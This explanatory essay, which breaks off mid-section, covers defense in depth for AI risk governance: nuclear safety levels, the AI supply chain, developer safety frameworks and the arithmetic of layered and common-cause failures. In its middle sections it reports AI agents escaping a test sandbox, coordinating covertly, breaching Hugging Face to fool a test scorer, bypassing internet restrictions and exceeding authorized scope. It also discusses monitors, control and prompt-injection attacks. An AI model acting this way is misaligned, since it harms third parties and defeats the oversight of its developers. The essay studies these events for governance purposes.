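# Defense in depth, independent oversight and public-private coordination in AI risk governance

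## What defense in depth means and who makes up the AI supply chain

Defense in depth means protecting against a harm with several different safeguards, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause it. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear reactors, and aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and computer security now use versions of it. More recently, researchers and governments have applied it to artificial intelligence, in particular to the severe harms the most capable models might contribute to: large cyberattacks, biological weapons, or AI systems that operate outside anyone's control.

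Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now do much of the work of preventing those harms. A wider arrangement would give some of that work to chipmakers, firms that rent out computing power, outside assessors, governments, and the people who run the hospitals, utilities and software that attackers would target. Each would be responsible for a layer, meaning one or more safeguards that can prevent, detect or limit a harm. Whether this arrangement is worth building depends on what each party can see and stop, and on whether the layers would fail independently or together.

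### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The fullest statement of the idea is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy. The report, known as INSAG-10, sets out five levels of defense, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails.

1. Prevent abnormal operation. Builders pick a suitable site, leave wide margins in the design and use proven materials, and operators train their staff and maintain the equipment.
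2. Catch deviations early. Control systems and routine inspection detect faults and bring the plant back to normal running.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe. Emergency systems start automatically and keep the reactor core from damage.
4. Manage an accident worse than the design assumed. Staff use whatever the plant has, including any source of fresh water, and above all protect the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in.
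5. Limit the harm outside the plant. Public authorities shelter or evacuate people and control the food supply.

Prevention comes first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions. Planners still prepare for evacuation, even when they expect the other four levels to hold. Early reactor designers used only three levels, roughly the first three above. The other two came from studies of severe accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels. The IAEA also kept five in its guidance on small modular reactors, while stressing that the levels need adequate independence from one another.

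Keeping the layers independent is the hard part. A fire or flood can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to contain it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail at once for the same reason. They guard against it by keeping backup systems physically apart and by using different kinds of equipment for the same job, so that one manufacturing defect cannot disable all of it.

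The IAEA report also has two rules that people tend to forget when they apply the idea elsewhere. Having several levels of defense does not justify running a plant with one missing, and good plans for managing accidents do not excuse a bad design. An AI company that cited its monitoring of users to justify releasing a poorly tested model would break both rules.

Outside authorities run the emergency response for a nuclear plant, and the regulator's independent review of the operator's safety case counts as a contribution to defense in depth. But a single operator runs the plant, and the plant's management is always directly responsible for its safety. Nobody has that role for an AI model once it has left the company that trained it.

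### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defense in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, of the University of Manchester, who in 1990 compared each defense to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the conditions in which the defense fails. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up and a hazard can pass through. The holes also move and change size, so defenses that stopped one hazard may let a later one through.

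Reason separated active failures from latent ones. An active failure is the unsafe act itself, such as a nurse giving a patient the wrong drug. A latent failure may sit unnoticed for months beforehand, as when a pharmacy stores two drugs in near-identical boxes side by side. When many organizations are involved, latent failures are the ones to look for. If a cloud company bans a suspicious customer but has no channel for warning its competitors, the missing channel is a latent failure even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

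Critics complain that people apply the picture to everything and support it with little else. It doesn't help with choosing slices. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) focuses on how an organization can tell which layers it needs and whether they cover enough of the risk. The picture can also mislead about why holes line up. In a reactor, they line up mostly through bad luck or a shared weakness, but a person who wants to misuse an AI model looks for the holes and tries again after each failure.

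The picture does show that the number of slices matters less than where their holes are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that if all the techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm fail in exactly the same conditions, combining them adds no protection.

### From reactors to AI models

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a series of scientific reviews of AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already used the Swiss cheese model. It argues that highly capable models are poorly understood, serve many purposes, change fast and are hard to inspect. Relying on any one line of defense would therefore be unwise, and finding the risks may take experts from several fields as well as the communities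 that would bear the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, gives another reason to involve outsiders, which is that a company's internal risk assessments are essential for safety but insufficient for proper oversight. It also found that outside audits needed more resources, expertise and access to systems than anyone then had.

Later that year, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) set out four layers of defense. Developers first train the model to limit undesired behavior. They then add filters around the finished product, and after release they monitor how people use it. The last layer is societal resilience, the capacity of institutions outside the company to resist, recover from and adapt to shocks.

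Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full edition of the report, extended the idea further beyond the model. They compare it with how societies fight infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. For AI, they write, the layers will include controls outside the model, such as on the reagents needed for a biological attack. They add that layering suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than diffuse social effects. They also find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm, which makes this outermost layer the least tested.

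These reports use "defense in depth" for two different arrangements. The first is within a single company, where a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type and what the model returns, and watches accounts for signs of abuse. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that practitioners mistake a hardened model for several layers of defense when it is only one, regardless of how much safety training it has had or how many instructions to behave safely its prompt contains.

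The other arrangement, the one that matters for governance, puts safeguards in the hands of different parties. Filters and monitors inside one company depend on the same budget, release date and chief executive, so all of them may weaken together if management decides to hurry. A cloud provider or a government office does not answer to that executive. Separate ownership does not guarantee independence, though. An assessor who relies on the developer's own test results will repeat the developer's mistakes, and two hosting companies that install the same filter will have the same weaknesses in their filtering.

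### One model, from chip to hospital

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding security flaws in software, including software hospitals use.

The AI supply chain begins with chip designers. Training a large model takes specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. The company that designs a chip usually doesn't manufacture it. Nvidia, for example, designs its GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Cloud providers buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centers and rent out the computing power to developers, though some developers run their own data centers.

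The next step is training. It starts with pre-training, the heaviest stage, in which the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text, images and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 report, this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The total can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one performs per second and by the running time in seconds. For example, a run on 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) uses roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

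Regulators like this number because a company can work it out before the model exists. But it measures effort and only loosely tracks danger. Developers can improve a model after pre-training, or let it calculate for longer each time someone uses it. They can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A safeguard that applies only to very large training runs would miss capabilities gained by these methods.

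A model should be evaluated before release. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might check whether it breaks into a copy of a hospital's records system. An audit checks whether a company's practices and claims meet a stated standard. The auditor would ask whether the company ran the break-in test it promised in its policy, whether it tested the version it then released, and whether it stored the model as securely as it claims. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts audits as one kind of evaluation, but the distinction is useful because neither result can be inferred from the other. A company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model. A clean evaluation also doesn't prove much by itself, since some models now behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

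At this point, the developer may already be using the model internally, where outsiders rarely see it. The developer can then release the model to the public in two ways. In the first, a hosting provider runs the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet. The host may be the developer or another company, and the customer may be a business that builds the model into its own product. The host can refuse any request because every request passes through a machine it controls.

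On the second route, the developer publishes an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, given enough computing power. (Open-source is a stricter term that usually also requires access to things like the code and training data.) Researchers benefit greatly because they can study the model directly, but nobody can recall the weights once they have been downloaded. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 update, cite studies in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques meant to make harmful knowledge hard to restore. They also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a hospital has months, not years, to prepare its defenses after a capability first appears in a restricted model and before it becomes widely available.

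The hospital itself is at the end of the chain and has probably never dealt with the developer. It can require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and keep backups offline. Anyone who protects a system that AI could be used to attack is a defender in this sense, including software maintainers, utilities and public health bodies. Companies that make DNA to order also provide a layer of defense against biological threats, since they can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

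Along this route each party sees a different stretch:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its direct buyers, the size of their orders and the chips' technical limits | A sale; some uses, if it builds controls into the chip | Where chips go after resale; usually, what runs on them |
| Cloud provider | The customer's stated identity and payments; how many chips it rents and for how long; power use and network traffic | A rental, before or after it begins | Usually, what the calculation is for; what the same customer rents elsewhere |
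| Developer | Training data, compute, test results, and activity on its own service | Training, release, and access through its own service | Abilities that its tests missed; what others do with published or stolen weights; classified intelligence about attackers |
| Hosting provider | Accounts, requests and outputs, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow | A request, an account, or its own hosting of a model | How the developer trained and tested the model, beyond what it discloses; what a customer does with an answer |
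| Independent assessor | The models and records that the developer opens to it | Nothing directly, unless a law, a contract or company policy gives its findings force | What the developer held back; how the model behaves after later changes |
| Government | Whatever law or agreement entitles it to see, plus its own intelligence | Sales, exports or releases, where the law gives it the power | Models in internal use that nobody reports |
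| Defender | Its own systems and many of the attacks on them | An attack on those systems, or its spread | What the next models can do, who has them, and when they will be widely available |

The blind spots differ from row to row, which is the main argument for spreading the work. A cloud provider might notice that a new customer wants an unusual quantity of chips, while a hosting provider notices the same person asking about hospital software. Either fact means little until someone combines the two, which seldom happens at present. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented. They also list deciding which party is best placed to deal with which risk as an open problem for policymakers. Spreading the work without deciding this could even make things worse if each party assumes that another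 has checked.

The rows are also less separate in practice than on paper. Google fills four of the seven roles, since it designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, and trains and hosts its own models. One decision by its management could create a gap in all four layers at once.

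## Whether developers can be left to manage the risk

Developers do most of their safety work under rules they wrote themselves. Those rules came under strain in 2026, which provides some evidence of how well they hold up.

### What developers do now

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recounts that sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish how they assess their models' risks and not to release models that crossed thresholds the companies themselves considered intolerable. Such commitments usually take the form of a safety framework built on if-then rules. A company names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests new models against that threshold and commits to particular safeguards if one crosses it.

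OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company first launched a model it treated as High in February 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI chose the thresholds and decided that Astra had crossed one.

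Most safeguards apply to models that customers use. OpenAI gives these models standing instructions, runs classifiers that flag or block dangerous requests, and has automatic reviewers check what its AI agents do. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. In many settings, OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

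Rules for models that only the developer uses came later. In 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of this internal deployment appeared to be absent. They warned that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, possibly with incomplete safeguards.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models. It expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It adopted both rules after an incident in July 2026.

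### The Hugging Face incident

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

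The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity so it could measure the models' full ability. It relied on containment instead. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no open connection to the internet and no permitted way to contact the other agents. A security tool monitored the network for suspicious activity.

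However, the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found ways to use it to get onto the internet and to leave each other messages. Two barriers that looked separate therefore failed through the same piece of software, in what is called a common-cause failure.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

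The following dates come mainly from the technical report by OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, during training. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
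| July 5 | The package service has failed under the agents' traffic, and a second alert follows. OpenAI takes the service offline and closes the gaps it knows about. Cyber tests resume on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
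| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on its own network leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compare notes and connect the cases. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

People at OpenAI had three warnings before the attack began. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May. This is a latent failure in Reason's sense, because OpenAI had the information but no reliable way to get it to the people who needed it.

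OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors that it was not running on these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system over the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The need to measure the model's full ability explains why the classifiers were off, but not why the monitors were, since monitors can watch a model without limiting what it does.

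Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell which model was involved. OpenAI had the models and the logs but had not noticed the attack.

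### Who pays for caution

The oldest argument for involving others is about incentives. A developer bears all the losses from delaying a release, but if it releases too early and something goes wrong, most of the damage may fall on other people.

Suppose a delay would cost a company an amount C and avoid a harm of size H that otherwise has probability p. Society gains from the delay if p × H is greater than C. The company gains only if s × p × H is greater than C, where s is the share of the harm it would bear itself. In a hypothetical case, a delay costs $100 million and avoids a 1% chance of a $50 billion harm. The expected harm is $500 million, five times the cost of the delay. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm faces an expected loss of $50 million, so it does better by releasing without delay. Whenever s is small, the company's benefit from avoiding the harm is much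 smaller than society's.

Liability law can raise s. Competition raises C because a delayed company also loses customers to its rivals. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* applies the same reasoning to training, arguing that models that put safety ahead of completing the task may lose ground to competitors' models.

This only partly fits what OpenAI did. After the incident, it paused some training and accepted what it called significant cost and delays. But the agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had selfish reasons to act. The incentive is weaker when a customer uses a model against a hospital and the developer suffers mostly in its reputation. The August pause is weak evidence of how a company would behave in that case.

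### Promises a company can rewrite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

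A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others carry on, the less careful ones end up with the most capable models. But if every developer adopts the same condition, at most one would have to pause, because only one company can have a significant lead at any time. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, none would have to pause.

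Developers can have good reasons to revise a framework. A rule written before agents could break into other companies' servers probably needs rewriting, and OpenAI's changes after July made its rules stricter. But the same company writes the framework, interprets it and can withdraw its commitments just when they become burdensome. Publishing the new version lets outsiders complain, but they can't hold the company to the old one unless someone outside the company has a say, through a contract or through laws on audits and releases.

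### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The METR investigation is a good test of this argument because OpenAI cooperated more than it had to. It gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The original plan was for two days on site, but when the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

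OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It chose which dates were covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned fixes. There was also too much material for the three investigators to read themselves, so they had to give much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable.

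METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers. It says these concerns affected judgment calls in drafting the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

This leaves the public record uneven. Outsiders have examined what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, and Hugging Face's announcement establishes when the attack became public. But OpenAI's account is the only source on the warnings in May and June and on why nobody stopped the run on June 27. That account is unflattering, which makes it more believable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed signals because OpenAI had published them. But a company could have left them out, and METR's terms would not have exposed the omission.

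Outsiders can do some checking, but only of what a developer chooses to open to them, and only for as long as it stays open. Oversight that has to work even when a company is uncooperative needs access that the company cannot withdraw.

### Harms that start elsewhere

Some threats never pass through a frontier developer's systems. Zelikow and colleagues stress the danger of strategic surprise from a hostile state, which might build models quite unlike anything private companies are making. Companies could not test those models without access to them. Governments may also have classified intelligence, law enforcement records and data from their own networks that no company can obtain.

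Open-weight models raise a similar problem. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident. Better monitoring at OpenAI will then not protect anyone from an attacker who uses one of them.

Even in July, part of the problem was outside the developer's control. The agents used Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and in the package service, which another company makes. OpenAI could have contained the agents better, but it could not have fixed Hugging Face's servers in advance or seen the intrusion from Hugging Face's side.

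I find no good reply to this argument on the companies' behalf, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the others. It shows that governments and defenders have work of their own to do, but it gives no reason to let anyone overrule a developer about its own models.

### Knowledge, speed and the pauses of 2026

One argument for leaving developers in charge is that they have the training data, the test results and the full records of what their agents did. They can also act sooner than a regulator, which would first have to request the logs. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

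Laws also take a long time to write, and a rule designed for this year's models may be a poor fit for next year's. Outside review can also do harm if it makes a company less willing to write things down or admit mistakes.

The pauses of 2026 strengthen the case, because no law or court order forced them:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It announced the pause in August and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28.
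- Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering tool-using training, tests and other work with its most capable models.
- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, gave the reason: the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

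The shelved release is the best evidence that developers can manage the risk themselves. OpenAI reportedly found a problem through its own testing and gave up a planned product before the public could use it, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. The August pause is weaker evidence because it followed a breach that had already hurt another company.

OpenAI's September pause in training complicates the case both for and against leaving developers to manage the risk. OpenAI was willing to stop again, but its new controls had not prevented another escape. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that got around its internet restrictions during a training run on September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to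 the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Readers outside the company could not easily tell which explanation mattered more.

In each case the company decided what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to restart. Outsiders cannot count the times managers considered a pause and decided against it. Although the pauses were voluntary, the companies were already facing fierce public criticism, which may be part of the reason they stopped.

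Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that governs the company's safety and security practices. Speaking for himself in a series of lectures, he argued that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters more (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. A company could be transparent on its own, but shared standards require agreement with other companies.

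### Where the proposals to spread the work differ

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are skeptical of predictions that AI will soon transform or destroy society. Even so, in September 2026 they proposed four lines of defense in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. (The name is that of their newsletter.)

Alignment means changing the model so it is less likely to act harmfully. Control means placing external limits on what the model can do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic ammette* lists sandboxes, human oversight and live monitoring as control measures. Downstream defenses protect the organizations an attacker would target, partly by giving them their own AI tools. Resilience means being able to restore systems after an attack succeeds.

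Whoever builds or runs the model is mostly responsible for the first two lines of defense. These do nothing to stop a malicious user who has his own model, so Kapoor and Narayanan want the other two lines to be outside the company. They also criticize AI companies for talking about defense in depth while putting most of their effort into alignment, and say cybersecurity specialists tend to treat control as a solved problem. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment, and they want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

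AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* disagrees with many advocates of regulation about government power. It argues against extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release, and favors government investment in resilience through ordinary policymaking. It warns that governments that fail to make this investment may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

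Zelikow and colleagues approach AI risk as a matter of national defense. They want the US government to be formally responsible for judging what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if people lost control of a highly capable one. For the most sensitive work, they propose an institution that can operate inside and outside the companies while protecting trade secrets. Companies and nonprofits would help, since government agencies may lack the expertise and equipment. Standards would begin as voluntary guidance. Democratic government, rather than the evaluators, would decide how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits.

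Stix and colleagues rely most on the company itself. They recommend tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) before internal use, limits on which staff may use the model, and two internal oversight bodies. They also recommend that the developer share key information with government agencies and plan jointly with them for emergencies. In return, companies might receive access to energy or help with security. Most of these layers would still answer to a single management. Stix and colleagues say they addressed companies because their report's scope was limited, and do not claim that companies are the best place to intervene.

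The events of July exposed a gap in the Apollo proposal. The agents broke out while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule requiring tests before internal use would have come too late. Safeguards have to begin during training, which is when the first message board appeared. The government institution that Zelikow and colleagues describe might have warned OpenAI about what such models could do, but it would not have been monitoring the company's network on June 27.

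Kapoor and Narayanan's second line of defense, control, is the most relevant to the incident. They argue that known techniques would have prevented it, and OpenAI's own review of its monitors supports this. But OpenAI was already responsible for control and had left its best monitors off. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want standards for how developers organize themselves, so that someone is responsible for making sure the controls are on.

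## How much protection several layers give

Every proposal to spread the work assumes that several imperfect safeguards protect people better than one. How much better depends on how often each safeguard fails and how often they fail together. The rate at which they fail together is harder to determine and usually matters more.

### The product rule

Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of such requests. If the layers fail independently, the first lets through 100 of every 1,000 requests, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. For any number of independent layers, the chance that all fail is the product of their failure rates, which here is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

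The rule has two conditions. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who illustrated them with a car's brakes. Each braking circuit must be able to stop the car by itself, and a fault in one must not impair the others.

When both conditions hold, mediocre layers combine into a very strong defense. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases. But if they always failed in the same cases, they would all fail together 10% of the time.

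A layer must also be able to detect the attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with illustrative failure rates. A user types instructions meant to override a model's rules. The model fails to resist 40% of these attacks, a filter on incoming requests misses 30%, and a filter on the answers misses 50%. Together they let through 6%.

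The result is different when the attacker hides the instructions in a document that the model reads later. The model alone lets through 80% of these attacks. The incoming filter, which checks only what the user types, lowers that only to 76%, and the output filter lowers it further to 42%. The largest drop, to 4.2%, comes from having a separate model with no power to act read untrusted documents first.

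Layers also have a cost, because false alarms add up. In the same example, the two filters wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Reliability engineers have a simple correction for common-cause failure, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share b of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, the shared causes contribute b × p, and each layer fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − b) × p. All n layers fail if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail separately:

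chance that all fail ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)^n

Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures are shared by all three. The chance that all three fail together is about 0.01 + 0.09^3, or 1.07%, which is about ten times the 0.1% chance if their failures were independent. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a shared failure, which doesn't depend on the number of layers. The sum double-counts cases where a shared failure and separate failures of all three layers coincide, but these are rare enough to ignore here.

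| Number of layers, each missing 10% | No shared failures | 10% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.51% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a fourth layer lowers the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of extra layers of the same kind can lower it below 1%. Keeping three layers and halving the proportion of shared failures lowers it to 0.59%.

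Even a weak layer can be useful if it fails for different reasons from the others. Suppose a fourth layer misses half of all attacks but shares no causes of failure with the first three. The risk falls to 0.54%, about half what it would be with a fourth layer of the usual kind, which misses only 10% of attacks. Once a few layers are in place, adding a different kind of layer therefore reduces risk more than adding another similar one.

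These inputs are illustrative, and the shared part could be much larger in practice. Even the nuclear industry has trouble estimating it. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues explain in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that common-cause failures are so rare that countries have to pool their operating experience to study them.

The model is also crude, because it assumes a shared cause disables either every layer or none. In practice, two hosting companies might install the same faulty filter while a third uses a different one. Engineers have more detailed models for such cases. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* describes one of the most widely used, which the US nuclear regulator supports with a database of past failures.

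Testers can get a first estimate of how much protection layered AI safeguards give by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them together. If three layers each miss 100 attacks out of 1,000 and fail independently, about one attack should get past all three. If 11 get past, that would fit about 10% of each layer's misses having a cause that all three share. Darapaneni and colleagues set their students a version of this exercise. It is harder to do when the layers belong to different companies, because testers need permission to attack all of them.

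### Attackers who try again

The figures so far are for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Detecting and stopping the attacker after 10 attempts cuts that chance to about 1%.

Even weak detection can have this effect. Suppose a monitor catches a failed attempt with probability d, and the attacker continues until he either succeeds or gets caught. His chance of succeeding before he is caught is q / (q + (1 − q) × d). With q at 0.1% and d at 10%, this is again about 1%. A monitor that misses 90% of failed attempts can therefore be very useful, as long as somebody acts on the ones it catches.

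But the attacker has to stay blocked. If he can open 100 new accounts and make 10 attempts from each, he is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of success. Common causes of failure also raise his chances. At the 1.07% chance per attempt from the beta-factor example, 10 attempts give him about a 10% chance of success.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not quite right. Repeating the same request usually produces the same refusal, so an attacker who does only that succeeds less often than the formula predicts. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and succeeds more often. Once he finds a method that works, he can reuse it and share it with others.

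### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared failures among seven techniques for making a model's own behavior safer. They considered seven conditions that could defeat them:

- High cost: the technique makes models so much weaker or more expensive that developers skip it.
- Capability jumps: AI abilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- Early deception: the model learns early in training to fake good behavior.
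- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together instead.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- Hard-to-judge work: checking an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
- Bad generalization: the model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

They then judged which conditions would defeat which techniques:

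| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they like | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge work, bad generalization |
| AI feedback | Another AI model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
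| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge work, bad generalization; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalization |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | High cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |
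| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined work | High cost, bad generalization; the paper is inconsistent about deception and collusion |

The three techniques at the top need few extra resources and fit the way companies already train models, but using all three leaves the same five conditions uncovered. Dung and Mai attribute this to a shared method. All three adjust a pre-trained model using feedback, so they depend on someone being able to recognize a good answer.

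The techniques with the fewest weaknesses cost the most. Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race will pay for them, but suggest that publicly funded projects might. Combining debate with representation engineering would cost less, and bad generalization is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no developer that had trained a highly capable general-purpose model with debate.

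The table records the judgment of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They didn't measure how often the techniques fail together. They also left out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the table. This difference is a reason to look for layers outside the model, but it doesn't show that those layers fail independently of one another.

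### Shared causes between organizations

Reliability engineers look for common-cause failures by asking what the components share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a room. The same approach works for organizations. Four shared causes are especially likely in AI oversight:

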